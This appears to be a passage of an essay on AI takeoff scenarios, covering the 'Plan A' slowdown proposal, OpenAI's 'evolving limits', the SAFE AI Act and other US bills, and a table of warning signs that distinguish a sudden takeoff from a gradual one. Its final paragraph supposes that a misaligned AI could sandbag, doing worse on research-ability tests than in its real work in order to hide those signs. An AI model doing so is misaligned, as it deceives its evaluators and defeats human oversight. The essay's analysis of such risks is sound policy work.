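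Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence forever, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Alexander, calls joint regulation with China the linchpin of the plan. In the story, the US government realises that it can't control events while the race continues, and that slowing down on its own would let China carry on. *A short summary of AI 2040* compares the result to an arms control deal that still allows research on making AI safe. The pace would be slow only compared with what the group otherwise expects. The economy might still double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with Kokotajlo.

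Plan A has an overhang problem of its own. Companies keep building data centres while governments hold back progress in algorithms. If the number of chips doubled every year for ten years, there would be about a thousand times as many. Anyone who then discovered a much more efficient algorithm could run it on an enormous scale. One reader argued that researchers would probably make such a discovery and publish it, and wanted governments to restrict publication. Kokotajlo answered that restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but that he was open to them if there were enough political will.

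Finnveden argued that if the American and Chinese governments both had an extremely efficient algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each could run it without the other knowing. Tracking large data centres would no longer reveal who was cheating.

A contributor who had worked on the project for months preferred to limit chips and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The scenario also describes a "Plan S", a much longer halt, which Kokotajlo said might be even better than Plan A. The main argument against it is that any agreement may eventually break down, and the race would then restart. Someone who thinks a new kind of algorithm is likely to cause a sudden takeoff should prefer Plan S, or at least stronger limits on research. Plan A is better suited to takeoff from today's language models, which need large data centres.

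OpenAI's position has moved too. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also propose "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people it becomes, and want companies to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI laboratories to agree on such limits. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had already backed independent auditors and shared standards, while saying that pacing AI did not mean stopping it.

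The safeguard rule would suit a takeoff of any speed because it depends on ability, not dates. The limit on superintelligence is much vaguer. Because it can evolve and also rises whenever people become more capable, it might never stop anything. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the whole proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

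Congress was considering firmer limits by then. On 19 November, three members of the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Act would include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and states could pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

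*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act with two other bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses recursive self-improvement. It would let the government's AI testing centre make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any internal use, which is when an AI could first begin to improve itself.

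Most of these measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, they would begin in July 2028, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI progress. The pace limits therefore suit a takeoff that starts late or lasts for years. The emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so it is the part that could help in a sudden takeoff soon after the bill became law. The bill had only one Republican sponsor in early December.

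The White House told developers of the most advanced AI to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

### Signs that should change the plan

People who prepare mainly for one kind of takeoff can decide in advance what evidence would change their minds. Most of the useful evidence is about how AI research is going, because the takeoff would be well under way by the time an AI began building molecular machines.

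| What to watch | In late 2026 | What would point to a sudden takeoff | What would point to a gradual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long software takes to double | Progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before | Each doubling is much shorter than the last | Doublings get longer although AI does more of the research |
| AI research done without people | Anthropic rated none of its work fully autonomous | Agents choose and finish open-ended projects that experts accept | People still have to supply the ideas |
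| Computing power for a leading model | Large data centres | A small group matches the leaders with a thousandth of the computation | The cost falls at a steady rate |
| Time from a new idea to a better model | Often months, because of training | Days, or an AI that improves by editing itself | Training still sets the pace |
| The leader's advantage over rivals | Months | It keeps growing | Several companies stay close together |

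Progress in mechanosynthesis belongs on a separate list because it isn't evidence of how fast AI will improve. Reusable tools, or a molecular part that moves, would make the nanotechnology route more plausible and would be a reason to monitor laboratories and suppliers more closely, even in a gradual takeoff.

One sign should rarely settle whether a takeoff will be sudden. Someone who gives a sudden takeoff a 10 per cent probability, and then sees a sign three times as likely before a sudden takeoff as before a gradual one, should raise that probability to 25 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to 50 per cent. Two signs with the same cause should count for less. For example, if an AI did more research without people and software improved faster as a result, that would be closer to one sign than to two.

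Waiting for certainty would be a mistake, though. Suppose one doubling takes a month, and the next two each take three quarters as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, all the later doublings would fit into the next seven weeks, about as long as the European Commission took to go from questioning Anthropic and OpenAI to planning an investigation. A company or government should therefore decide beforehand what it will do after the second shorter doubling, such as stopping all use of the newest model for AI research until outsiders have tested it.

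Ignoring a real takeoff would be a worse mistake than stopping for a false alarm. After a false alarm, the company can start again having lost some weeks of progress, but if the takeoff is real and nobody acts, there may be no later chance to correct the error. Frequent false alarms would still do harm, because people would learn to ignore them and rivals that did not stop would catch up.

A misaligned AI could also hide these signs by doing worse on tests of research ability than in its real work. If it did much better work for its users than on the tests, that would be a reason to prepare for a sudden takeoff, even if every row of the table looked reassuring.
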